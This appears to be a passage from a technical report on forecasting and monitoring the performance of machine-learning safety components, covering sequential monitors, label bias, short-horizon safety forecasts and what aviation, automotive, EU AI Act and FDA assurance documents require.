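The simple average reacts fastest, but with one label per step and a short window it raises far too many false alarms. Labelling 50 cases per step instead of one cuts the betting score's delay from 349 steps to 131, but raises the number of labels used in that time from 349 to 6,550. This is worthwhile if labels are easy to obtain and time is short. A window that discards old bets loses the lifetime guarantee, because each step then starts a new test. False alarms nevertheless stayed within the limit here.

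Timans and colleagues also tested the monitor on satellite images from later years than the training data and on ship turbines that wear out. The betting score was again the fastest of the methods that control false alarms. They show that it can take longer to detect a shift when the good period before it is longer, as in the example of 10,000 good cases.

### Linked cases and late labels

All of these guarantees can fail if the operator counts linked cases separately. If the bet doubles the score at each miss, missing one pedestrian in seven consecutive frames multiplies the score by 128, which is enough for an alarm. Timans and colleagues don't require independent cases, but they require the chance of a miss to stay below the limit given everything seen so far. Consecutive frames break that condition, so the operator should score whole encounters, as in the release test. *The Premise Is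 the Problem* (2026) warns that a monitor's scores can also be dependent because the errors of the forecasts it monitors are dependent, and that overlapping data and a model that keeps adapting can make this worse.

Late labels add to the delay. If a hospital gets 100 labelled cases a week but each outcome takes six months to appear, noticing a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 38 weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method still works when labels arrive late and in batches, but it doesn't remove the delay. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that sequential tests had not yet been used to judge whether such delayed evidence is enough to govern a system.

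### Which error the guarantee controls

A cap on false alarms limits how often good components are withdrawn, but not how long a bad one stays in use. Keeping a bad component in use is the more serious error when a false acceptance is 99 times as bad as a false rejection.

Suppose that at release there was a 0.5% chance that the detector's true miss rate was 2%, which the operator now considers unacceptable. Under the release rule, the operator rejects a detector when this chance exceeds 1%. If the operator applied the same rule after release, they would withdraw the detector once the score reached about 2, which can happen after a single early miss. This would be too hasty, because waiting for another hundred cases risks only the harm in those cases, not the harm of a whole deployment. But waiting until the score reaches 100 before doing anything is too slow.

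A better plan is to start with the least disruptive steps and escalate as the score rises. The operator could label more cases when the score reaches 5, switch on a fallback at 10, and withdraw the detector at 100. A good detector's score has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety. If the operator has labelled 500 cases and found eight misses, there may be no alarm, even though the exact 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 2.9%. An operator who has to show that the detector still meets a 2% requirement should track this upper limit too, adjusted for repeated checks.

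### Forecasts a few seconds ahead

Monitors that track error rates react only after many errors. To prevent a particular accident, a system must recognise danger while there is still time to avoid it. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a monitor that forecasts a safety measure a few seconds ahead and acts on the tail of the forecast.

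The main example is a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway while a network estimates its distance from the centreline from camera images. The safety measure is the true distance minus 5 metres, so a value of zero or more is a violation. A forecasting model receives recent values of this measure, the network's recent outputs, and facts about the scene such as cloud cover. It predicts a distribution of the measure for each of the next three seconds. Three seconds is about the minimum time a person needs to take over at 30 miles per hour. The monitor warns if a high quantile of the distribution reaches zero.

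Sharifi and colleagues also forecast whether the aircraft would violate a heading limit and whether a simulated car would leave its lane in fog, rain and snow. They compared four forecasting models, and the table gives results for the transformer, which they recommend. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted.

| | Precision and recall, median | Precision and recall, 95% quantile | Precision and recall, 99.5% quantile |
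|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, distance | 99%, 98.5% | 97%, 99.7% | 92%, almost 100% |
| Aircraft, heading | 80%, 62% | 52%, 82% | 31%, 93% |
| Car, lane | 88%, 63% | 71%, 92% | 61%, 98.5% |

Warnings based on the median would have missed 37% of the car's violations, while those based on the 99.5% quantile missed 1.5%. But with the 99.5% quantile, about four in ten warnings for the car were false, as were about seven in ten for the aircraft's heading. Sharifi and colleagues consider false warnings much less harmful than missed violations. That is reasonable for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop and wait, but needless braking on a road can kill people, according to SMIRK's hazard analysis.

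These results probably overstate how well the monitor would do in a new place. The researchers trained the models on the earlier part of each simulated run and tested them on the later part, so the test contained no new runs. They also appear to count every second of a violation, including violations that had already begun, which are easy to predict.

The forecasting models were trained and compared using measures such as quantile loss. Relative to the size of the safety measure, the transformer's loss at the 99.5% quantile was 0.001 for the aircraft's distance, 0.049 for its heading and 0.023 for the car. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the quantile is calibrated. Even with a calibrated quantile, the true value would exceed the forecast in 0.5% of all moments, so if violations occur in only 2% of moments, the monitor could miss a quarter of them.

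More warning time generally made the forecasts worse. When the researchers extended the horizon from 3 to 12 seconds for the aircraft, the best model's combined score for precision and recall fell, and the transformer lost its lead to an older model that predicts one step at a time.

The transformer needs little computing time or memory. It took about 2 milliseconds per forecast, compared with the 10 milliseconds that one autonomous racing competition allows for a planning and control cycle. It used about 175 megabytes of memory, and its peak of 700 megabytes, in the most demanding configuration, is 17.5% of what a small embedded processor has. But the researchers tested it on a data-centre graphics processor, so a forecast would probably take longer on a vehicle's own computer.

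### Predicting safety from images

Sharifi and colleagues' method needs the true distance from the centreline, which many vehicles can't measure reliably. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use recent camera images and control commands to predict the probability that a vehicle will be safe a set number of steps later. One design predicts this probability directly. Another compresses each image to a short list of numbers, forecasts how those numbers will change, and classifies the forecast scene as safe or unsafe.

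They tested both designs on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and small physical racing cars. The design with a separate forecasting step did better over long horizons. Predicting a calibrated probability was also easier than predicting a "safe" or "unsafe" label. Forecast images look different from real ones, which can cause errors in the component that predicts safety. To reduce this problem, Mao and colleagues adjust that component during use, without labels, until it makes confident and consistent predictions for slightly altered copies of the same image. This substantially reduced false positives.

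To calibrate the probabilities, the researchers sort held-out cases by predicted probability into groups of equal size. In each group, they repeatedly draw random samples and measure the gap between the average prediction and the share of cases that stayed safe. A high quantile of these gaps becomes the margin on either side of any new prediction that falls in that group. For example, a prediction of 90% might become an interval from 84% to 96%.

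The guarantee requires calibration cases from independent runs. Because it covers only averages, some situations can be much less safe than the rest of their group even when the guarantee holds.

Mao and colleagues expect the intervals to widen when a vehicle enters unfamiliar conditions. Their procedure doesn't ensure this, because the margin depends only on the predicted probability. If the model is wrongly confident about an unfamiliar scene, that scene gets the same margin as a familiar one with the same prediction.

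### Updating the forecast with field data

Labels from a random sample of field cases can improve the forecast as well as trigger alarms. Suppose the release test found ten misses in 1,000 cases, and 1,000 field cases contain 20. Starting from a flat prior and adding all the data gives an expected miss rate of about 1.5%. If conditions have changed, this is too low, because half of the data describe the old conditions. Counting each test case as a tenth of a field case gives 2.0%. The right weight depends on how much conditions have changed, which someone has to judge.

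If the operator stops labelling as soon as an alarm goes off, the measured miss rate will tend to be too high, because a chance run of misses makes an alarm more likely. The operator can correct for this by drawing a fresh sample, or by using a bound that remains valid no matter when labelling stops.

The forecaster can also add the deployment's shortfall to the record used to bound future forecasts. Operators also need to report deployments without alarms, because a record that contains only failures would make later bounds too cautious.

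### When only flagged cases get labels

Labels cost money, so an operator may label only the cases that a monitor flags as suspicious, such as encounters in which the radar and the camera disagree.

| | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% |

An operator who labels only the flagged encounters measures a miss rate of 20%, ten times the true rate of 2%. Dividing the 1,000 known misses by all 100,000 encounters gives 1%, which is half the true rate and equal to the rate the forecast allowed, so no alarm goes off. Neither figure changes if a new kind of miss appears that the radar also fails to detect.

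The operator can correct the bias by also labelling a random sample of the unflagged encounters. If the operator labels all 5,000 flagged encounters and 1% of the unflagged ones, each miss found among the unflagged ones counts as 100. The estimate is then right on average, with a margin of about ±0.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Spreading the same 5,950 labels at random over all encounters would give ±0.4. The best division puts only about 1,000 of the labels on flagged encounters and gives ±0.3. Flagged encounters are useful for finding faults and retraining, but most of the labels for estimating the miss rate should go to unflagged encounters.

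In medicine, the same bias can hide every missed diagnosis. In the IDx-DR trial, the system missed the disease in 25 people, who were identified only because experts graded images whether or not the system referred the patient. A clinic that gives eye examinations only to referred patients would find none of those 25, and the system's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

A component that abstains can create a similar gap. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) considers a system that learns whether an answer was right only if it releases the answer. The system can measure how risky a type of question is only by answering some, and after a shift those answers may break the error limit. The paper proves that no method that ever releases answers can guarantee the limit under every possible shift. When the component hands a case to a person, the operator can avoid part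 of this problem by recording the component's unreleased answer and comparing it with the person's.

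## What assurance standards ask of a performance prediction

An assurance standard sets out the evidence developers need before an assessor or regulator will accept a safety-related product. Standards for machine learning mostly call for developers to choose a performance target, state the operating conditions, test on separate data and monitor the component in use. As of December 2026, none of the main standards sets a general minimum accuracy for learned components or a required level of confidence in reaching the target, so developers have to justify both figures themselves.

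### EASA's objectives for aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published the most detailed list of objectives. Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), covers components that assist people or work alongside them. EASA describes the objectives as a first set rather than definitive guidance, so they don't bind anyone directly. They can still have force in practice. According to its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA was already applying its early concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one particular product.

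The concept paper asks the applicant, the company seeking approval, to choose performance measures that reflect the hazard and to estimate conservatively how often each kind of failure will occur. The applicant then works out how much worse the component might perform in use than in development, and adds a margin to cover the difference. Suppose a camera system that finds the runway is allowed to fail on at most 3% of approaches, and its failure rate could be one percentage point higher in use than in development. Its failure rate in development must then be 2% or less. If the margin is too large, the applicant has to find a tighter bound on the difference or change the surrounding system.

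EASA warns that these errors are averages, so a good bound can hide poor results in one condition. It partly makes up for this by asking applicants to look for regions of the operating conditions where errors are unusually high, and to test every pair of parameter values, such as fog with dusk. With ten parameters of three values each, that means 405 pairs instead of 59,049 full combinations. Each image covers 45 pairs, so a perfectly balanced test set of 2,700 images would contain 300 examples of every pair. EASA doesn't say how many examples are enough, and these tests can still miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions occur together.

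EASA applies the same principle to uncertainty in machine-learning components as in conventional aircraft systems, which is that applicants should account for it in a way that doesn't compromise safety. They should minimise the effects of randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and assess the remaining effects at the level of the whole system. They should address gaps in the component's training through better data and testing. EASA doesn't give a confidence level for either kind of uncertainty.

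The paper's clearest limit is that EASA will initially refuse learned components containing items at assurance levels A and B, the two highest for airborne systems. These levels broadly correspond to failures that could destroy an aircraft or kill some of the people on board. For the next class down, existing guidance for large aeroplanes permits about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that rate at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. A large fleet can collect that many hours, but the most critical functions would need three billion, which is out of reach, so the exclusion seems right for now.

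### A guarantee for unseen data

EASA also asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap is the difference between a component's error on its training data and its error in use. Under such a bound, this gap is smaller than some tolerance ε with probability above 1 − δ, taken over the training sets that the developers might have drawn. The guarantee assumes that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data.

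The concept paper gives a classical bound as an example. It depends on the number of training examples n and the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way:

√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

With a VC dimension of 1,000, 100,000 training examples and a δ of 1%, the bound is 0.23. The usual textbook version has a few extra terms and is slightly looser. A detector with a 2% error in training could therefore have a 25% error in use. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would require about 124 million examples. With a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for a modern network, it would require about 124 billion. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

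It therefore also allows bounds that come from a separate test set and don't depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,000 independent test examples are enough to show, with 99% confidence, that the error in use is within one percentage point of the test error, for a network of any size. EASA describes the need for a large test set as the drawback of this approach, but 23,000 test examples is a small number compared with 124 million training examples. In practice, an applicant can meet this objective with an ordinary lower bound on performance, calculated from labelled test data.

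A further objective is to verify the bound against the test data. If the bound was derived from those data, this adds nothing, and the applicant needs a second sample. If it came from the classical formula, almost any component would pass, because the test error is very unlikely to be 23 points above the training error. The check can show that a bound is wrong, but not that it is narrow enough to be useful.

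EASA's rule on independent data also allows test data that closely resembles the training data. The test set must have no data point in common with the training data, but two consecutive video frames of the same landing are different data points, so an applicant could put one in each set. Applicants may have to replace the test set if they change the component after seeing the results, which protects only against repeated testing. Developers have to separate the data by flight to forecast performance on new flights, and by airport to forecast it at new airports.

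### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project to find out whether applicants could meet these objectives. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) reports tests on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The researchers came from an Airbus subsidiary, France's national testing laboratory and a software company.

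For moderately sized networks, some of the bounds were precise enough to give confidence that results on the test data would persist, but for deep networks the bounds were inconclusive. The effect of a network's design also varied from bound to bound, and some measures of complexity got worse as the networks' performance on new data improved. An applicant who calculated several bounds before choosing one could pick the most favorable, so applicants should choose a bound before calculating any.

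Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing the bounds with hypothesis tests, simulations and conformal prediction. These additions are sensible, but they also need data that resemble actual use. For example, the conformal intervals for steel lost more than half their coverage on records from new sources.

The project's results on data are therefore more serious. Its researchers identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and none of the methods they tried could isolate even a few of them. The methods gave "fuzzy" information that needed expert analysis. This is because measuring how well a dataset represents the world would require knowing the true distribution of everything the component will meet. Even if a developer calculates a bound to two decimal places, the claim that it applies at a particular airport still depends on judgement.

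Galibert and colleagues also question targets such as the 95% accuracy set for spotting aircraft damage, because accuracy doesn't measure how the other 5% of cases are distributed. If those cases are mostly faint scratches, the system may be very useful, but not if they are mostly lightning strikes near a fuel tank.

### Monitoring an approved component

Before an aircraft system enters service, EASA asks the applicant to define what it will measure, the target values, the thresholds for action and the evaluation periods. The measurements should show whether the design assumptions, including those about operating conditions, still hold. EASA suggests repeating the original safety analysis with data from service.

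EASA's monitoring objective leaves the thresholds and periods to the applicant and doesn't mention the chance of a false alarm or the delay before a real one. A monitor that needs 24 misses to notice that the miss rate has doubled would satisfy the objective, but it would be little help for a system that misses once a year. EASA does make prediction easier by not yet accepting components that continue to learn in use, so an approved version changes only when somebody decides to change it.

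### The status of the aviation rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that would turn this work into detailed specifications. The terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 of the concept paper as the starting point. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for all of aviation, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

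Comments on EASA's first AI proposal closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had yet to respond to them and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) had given 2026 as the date for that second proposal. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale that it would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations (*Navigating the Runway*). Until EASA has finished both steps, its AI objectives bind an applicant only through the conditions for a particular project.

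In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. It adds coverage of reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and systems that may operate with no person present. Developers of this last kind of system will find it harder to rely on a pilot to take over when a component abstains.

Manufacturers also want an industry standard that describes how to comply. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing aviation software standards fall short because requirements drive conventional development, whereas data drive the development of a learned component. A joint committee that the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up in 2019 has been writing a replacement, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and SAE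 International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

### Road vehicles

ISO published its specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It is voluntary, and it extends ISO 21448 and the companion standard for faults, ISO 26262, to learned components. Developers who follow it derive the component's safety requirements from the vehicle's. They then specify and check the datasets, test the component, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor it after release. The specification also covers how far developers can trust the software tools they use to build a model.

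ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the developer to set numerical performance limits. For a pedestrian detector, the developer could derive the limit from an accident budget like the one that led to a miss rate of 0.5%. The developer would also have to define the operating conditions, show that the test data cover them, and explain why failures such as missing a child in fog don't make the average misleading. Two manufacturers could follow the same process and accept detectors with very different miss rates, because one has a better fallback or has assumed that pedestrians are rarer. An assessor therefore has to examine the calculation behind the limit as well as the detector.

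### Methods for any sector

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a free method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, which cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a template that links a claim to its evidence. Together, the templates form the component's part of the safety case.

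AMLAS calls for performance and robustness requirements, and for verification data that the people who train the component don't see. It doesn't set numerical limits, so SMIRK's developers, who followed AMLAS, chose their own for misses and false alarms. The method's main advantage over a bare test result is that an assessor who uses it can see where such a limit came from and dispute it.

In 2024, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that describes how to use AI in safety functions but contains no requirements. Their joint work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

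This work builds on IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, which sets numerical targets. For a function that operates continuously, its strictest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The target applies to a complete safety function, so engineers have to divide it among the parts. Ordinary testing could not show that a learned component by itself meets the target.

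### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these instruments that is itself a law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Other articles require them to test the system against measures and probability thresholds set beforehand, and to monitor it after sale.

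The article doesn't specify what level is appropriate or require an interval. A provider whose system found 95 of 100 pedestrians and one whose system found 950 of 1,000 could both declare a recall of 95%, although the second has much stronger evidence. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to support the Act, and these could require providers to state the uncertainty. That improvement would take little work, since anyone who can report the percentage already has the counts.

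On 7 May 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component of a product. The consultancy IntuitionLabs gives these as the latest dates on which the rules can start to apply. The European Parliament dealt with the amendments at first reading in June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

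Aircraft and road vehicles come under separate provisions, which require the EU to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. This is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act. The substance of Article 15 would apply to a pedestrian detector in a car through vehicle law.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration judges each device on its own evidence. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals, show results for relevant patient groups, and test on data independent of the development data. It also discusses plans for monitoring performance after release. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to convince the agency in some other way. Manufacturers must meet any conditions the FDA attaches to an authorisation,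 such as the restriction of IDx-DR to one model of camera.

The FDA has gone further than most on updates. Its guidance, finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the changes, the tests that each new version must pass, and the likely effects on patients. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The plan therefore settles in advance what happens when a performance forecast no longer applies because the component has changed.

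| Instrument | Who proposes the target | What it asks about uncertainty | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Applicant | Conservative failure estimates, bounds and margins | Only through conditions for a particular project |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Developer | An argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | No |
| AMLAS | Developer | An argument linked to evidence | No |
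| AI Act, Article 15 | Provider | No interval | Not until 2027 or 2028 |
| FDA draft guidance | Manufacturer, subject to FDA review | Confidence intervals | No, but conditions of authorisation are |

### What a forecast would need to count as evidence

These documents mainly address ordinary tests, and none explains when an assessor should accept a forecast for a place where the developer has few or no labels. Suppose a company wants to install its runway detector at a new airport. It forecasts with 95% confidence that version 4 will find the runway on at least 97% of daylight approaches during the first six months. The table lists what the company would need to show. The middle column is drawn from existing documents, and the last is inferred from how such forecasts fail.

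| The forecast needs | Existing documents ask for | Inferred additions |
|---|---|---|
| A stated population and time span | Defined operating conditions (EASA, ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS) | The expected mix of conditions, and an end date |
| Assumptions that someone can check | Measures and thresholds for design assumptions (EASA) | The same for the forecast's statistical assumptions |
| Coverage shown on past deployments | Nothing; the nearest is EASA's check of a bound on test data | The whole requirement |
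| A width suited to the decision | Margins that feed into the safety assessment (EASA) | A confidence level derived from the costs of the two errors |
| Independent data | Separate test data (EASA, AMLAS, FDA) | Separation by flight, patient or site |
| A qualified tool | Qualification or confidence in tools (EASA, ISO/PAS 8800) | Application to the forecasting program itself |
| A rule for when it lapses | Thresholds and evaluation periods (EASA); change plans (FDA) | Automatic expiry of the forecast |

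The mix of conditions is often the easiest assumption to check. If the detector finds the runway on 99% of clear approaches and 80% of foggy ones, the forecast of 97% holds as long as fog affects no more than about one approach in ten. The company can check how often fog occurs in the airport's weather records, without labelling any images. Other assumptions are harder to check. For instance, the company must label some of the new images to test the disagreement bound's assumption about the critic.

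Hardly anyone can meet the requirement to show coverage on past deployments, because confirming it for a 95% bound takes 59 forecasts without a miss. The company can avoid this requirement by labelling a random sample of approaches. If the detector finds the runway on all of 99 independent approaches to the new airport, the exact binomial bound puts its success rate above 97% at 95% confidence. This bound is mathematically proven to have its stated coverage, so it needs no track record. At 20 approaches a day, collecting the sample would take less than a week, but the company should spread it over several months to include more varied weather. A track record is therefore necessary only for forecasts whose assumptions nobody can prove, which include nearly all forecasts made without labels.

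The width of the forecast interval determines what the forecast can be used for. If the lower bound were 88% instead of 97%, the company could not use it to justify installing the detector, but it might justify a trial in which pilots ignore the detector and engineers compare its output with what happened. An assessor who rejects a bound for one use should still consider it as evidence for others.

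Assessors also have to consider the forecasting program. In a paper for aviation authorities in the Asia-Pacific region, EASA (2026) proposes that an organisation may not need to qualify an AI-based tool if somebody independently verifies all of its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. A program that calculates a binomial bound may not need qualification, because a second program can repeat the calculation. A model that predicts accuracy from unlabelled images would need it, because people use such a model when they can't check the answer. The best way to qualify the model would be to run it on many earlier sites whose labels have since arrived. An assessor also needs the record of those results to judge coverage.

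The forecast should lapse on its end date, or earlier if the company retrains the detector, changes its decision threshold or replaces the camera. It should also lapse if the share of fog exceeds the stated limit or a monitor raises an alarm. EASA already treats a move to another airport as a change that may need a new approval. The rule that the forecast lapses automatically is inferred. Without it, an operator can leave an old figure in the safety case until somebody proves it wrong, which may take an accident.

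### Whether standards should fix a confidence level

Some standards set a confidence level for other kinds of evidence. ISO 26262 uses 70% when a manufacturer argues from field experience that an existing part is safe enough to reuse. One way of assessing hardware under IEC 61508 requires more than 90% confidence that the system meets its target failure rate. A standard for learned components could also set a confidence level for performance predictions.

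The best reason to fix the level is that developers could no longer choose it after seeing the results. ISO 21448 does not specify a level, and whether the detector with six misses in 2,000 encounters passes depends on which one is chosen. A fixed level would also let a regulator compare products, and would help small authorities that have no statisticians to argue with a large manufacturer.

A strict confidence level requires fewer tests than one might expect. The table shows how many tests without a failure are needed to rule out a failure rate of 1% at each confidence level.

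| Confidence | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 120 |
| 90% | 230 |
| 95% | 299 |
| 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 688 |

Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99.9% triples the number of tests required, while reducing the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten multiplies it by ten. Most of the testing burden on developers therefore comes from the permitted failure rate, which standards would still leave to the hazard analysis.

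People who would leave the level to the safety case point out that the right level depends on the consequences. A level of 99% may suit a pedestrian detector, but it would needlessly keep a useful product off the market if applied to a tool that helps mechanics find scratches. A fixed level can also draw attention away from doubts about whether the test was sound, which are often larger, because a developer could meet the standard's 95% and have no reason to address them.

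A single confidence level would also be much harder to meet with some kinds of evidence than with others. With labelled tests, 99% confidence takes about twice as many cases as 90%. With a record of past deployments, a conformal bound takes at least 99 deployments at the 99% level but only nine at the 90% level. A standard that required 99% would in effect prevent most companies from using forecasts based on past deployments. That may be right for a detector whose failure could kill someone, because it would push developers to collect labels, but for a component with a good fallback it would exclude useful evidence.

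A default confidence level for each class of severity would meet most of these objections. Aviation already grades its requirements by severity, and a similar table could set, for example, 90% where a failure causes only inconvenience and 99% where it could kill. Developers could depart from the default if an independent reviewer approved the reason before the test. The safety case would still have to address whether the data were representative and the assumptions sound. The table would only stop developers from making up for weak evidence by choosing a lower confidence level.
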